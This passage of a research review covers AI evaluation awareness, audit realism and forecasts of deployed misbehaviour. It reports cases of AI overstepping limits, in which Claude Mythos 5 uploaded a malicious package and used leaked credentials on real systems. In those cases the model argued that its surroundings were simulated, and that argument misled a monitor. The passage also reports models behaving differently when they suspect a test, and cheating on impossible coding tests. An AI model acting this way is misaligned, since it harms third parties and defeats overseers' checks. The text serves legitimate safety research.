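The model may consider that it is being tested without believing it. The 96% figure is also only a hit rate, and measuring how well the model tells tests from real use requires a false-positive rate too. Its d′ would be only about 0.5 if it also considered this possibility in 90% of ordinary conversations, but about 3 if it did so in 10% of them.

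Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Searching the models' outputs for remarks about tests would therefore have missed most of their awareness and made the newer model look less aware than the older one.

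Awareness of being tested matters more if it changes how a model behaves, and Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that it does. Removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced such behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how these choices changed or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for awareness.

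### Making audits look real

Auditors can try to make their tests harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well this works for Petri, the auditing agent from the saboteur audit. They showed a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an audit transcript and a transcript from real use, and asked which was the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the real transcript for the test, so it would be 50% if the judge were guessing.

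In 50 audits, Petri gave a model a programming bug to fix and a test that no honest solution could pass, and told it not to change the tests. The win rate, or how often the judge was wrong, was 4.6% when Petri generated all the materials itself. It rose to 32.8% when Petri could use instructions, tool definitions and code from real projects, so the judge was still right about two thirds of the time.

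Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Making the scenario more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the new version raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. Tests of the rare, dangerous situations that auditors care about most may therefore be the hardest to disguise.

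The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the programming tasks. Its suspicion that it is being tested may not affect this behaviour, or the audits may not have been convincing enough to remove that suspicion. Kissane and colleagues call the result preliminary. Their main comparison also used only 25 real transcripts, all from one researcher's coding work.

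### Real systems taken for a simulation

Models can also treat a real setting as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

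In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, but later decided it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, and were much more likely to recognise a real system.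 Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing.

The case adds to the labelling problem described earlier, because even a model's private reasoning may be a poor record of what it believes. That reasoning can also mislead an observer. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the harm was simulated.

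Another incident shows how little one episode can reveal about a disposition. An internal research model showed apparently good judgement by stopping its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when the researchers reran the episode.

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so their results clearly failed to carry over to real settings. None of the audits included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The 30% rate is therefore an uncertain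 guide to what they would do on a real network.

A similar incident occurred in AISI's own testing, where the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked even when it said, in response to a direct question, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

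Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems sensible, since Mythos 5 used the same reasoning to excuse its behaviour when the situation was real. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

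### Predicting behaviour in real use

A more direct way to check whether results carry over is to predict how often a model will misbehave and compare the prediction with the rate in real use. Outsiders can rarely do this because users' conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports such a comparison, done at OpenAI using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024.

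Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A judge model then checked the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, such as concealing uncertainty. They compared the resulting rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations per model.

The predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. These errors are small compared with the range of the rates, which varied by a factor of about 10,000. GPT-5.1 had learned to use web search as if it were a calculator, a fault specific to that model, and the old conversations brought this out at about the same rate as real use.

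Errors of this size still matter for anyone who needs a base rate. If the predicted rate is 0.1%, the real one could plausibly be between about 0.01% and 1.1%. For the detector in the earlier example, with a 60% hit rate and 2% false positives, the share of its alarms that are correct would be between about 0.3% and 25%.

For the six categories of behaviour connected with agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task was complete, prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two thirds of the conversations sampled from WildChat had no more than two messages from the user. Success in predicting ordinary chat is therefore weak evidence about agents that use tools over long tasks.

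Sheahan and Carroll also had a model judge how several companies' models replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. The 11 models that also had Petri scores ranked almost the same on both (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising, because Petri is designed to bring out rare, serious misbehaviour, while WildChat is full of everyday requests. Ordinary conversations may contain signs of how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, which would make it a less valid measure of serious misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right.

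The study compares rates of visible behaviour, so it does not show whether an observer could identify a hidden disposition in real use. Testing that would require a separate way to establish which deployed models have such a disposition.

### What research on human lies suggests

Researchers have trained programs to detect lies in people's writing and speech for much longer than they have studied lies by AI agents. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of this work in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and combined the results of 3,653 classifiers. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% interval 71.2–77.4%), compared with 50% for guessing. Newer methods had not raised accuracy much, and large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical classifiers once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the studies.

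Only 12% of the 289 reports used fully verifiable statements, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or be truthful but could not verify each statement. Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher when statements were labeled true or false based on these instructions, after similar adjustment. Instructed lies may be easier to distinguish from truthful statements than lies people choose to tell. If the same is true of AI agents, tests that instruct a model to lie will overstate how well observers detect unrequested lies, and games that permit bluffing may do so too.

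Accuracy also fell, from an adjusted 81.1% to 76.4%, when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset. They had tested only 24% of the classifiers in the review this way. Accuracy may fall further in real use, because a second research dataset can share many features with the first, and the field relies mostly on fake reviews and accounts of past experiences.

The classifiers performed poorly when base rates were unequal. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, their average predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% achieved by always giving the more common answer.

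These figures come from studies of people and don't apply directly to AI agents, because researchers can read an agent's activations and rerun its conversations. But observers of AI agents have the same problems with labels, unfamiliar data and base rates, and the human studies suggest that better classifiers alone will not solve them.

### An outside review of a developer's conclusions

Developers already rely on audits to decide whether their models are safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, partly because severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to be adversarial, its analysis of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment.

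Four lines of evidence are stronger than one only if they can't all fail for the same reason. If models recognise tests and behave well in them, both the current assessment and the experience with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of being tested among the report's limitations, along with misalignment that appears only in certain situations and is harder to find than expected.

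METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

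If a model can't cause a catastrophe, developers can conclude that it is safe without being able to detect its dispositions. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and developers then have to rely more on audits.

The review is an expert judgement, not a measurement, because nobody has a ground truth for these models. It was also fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples found only in that version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.
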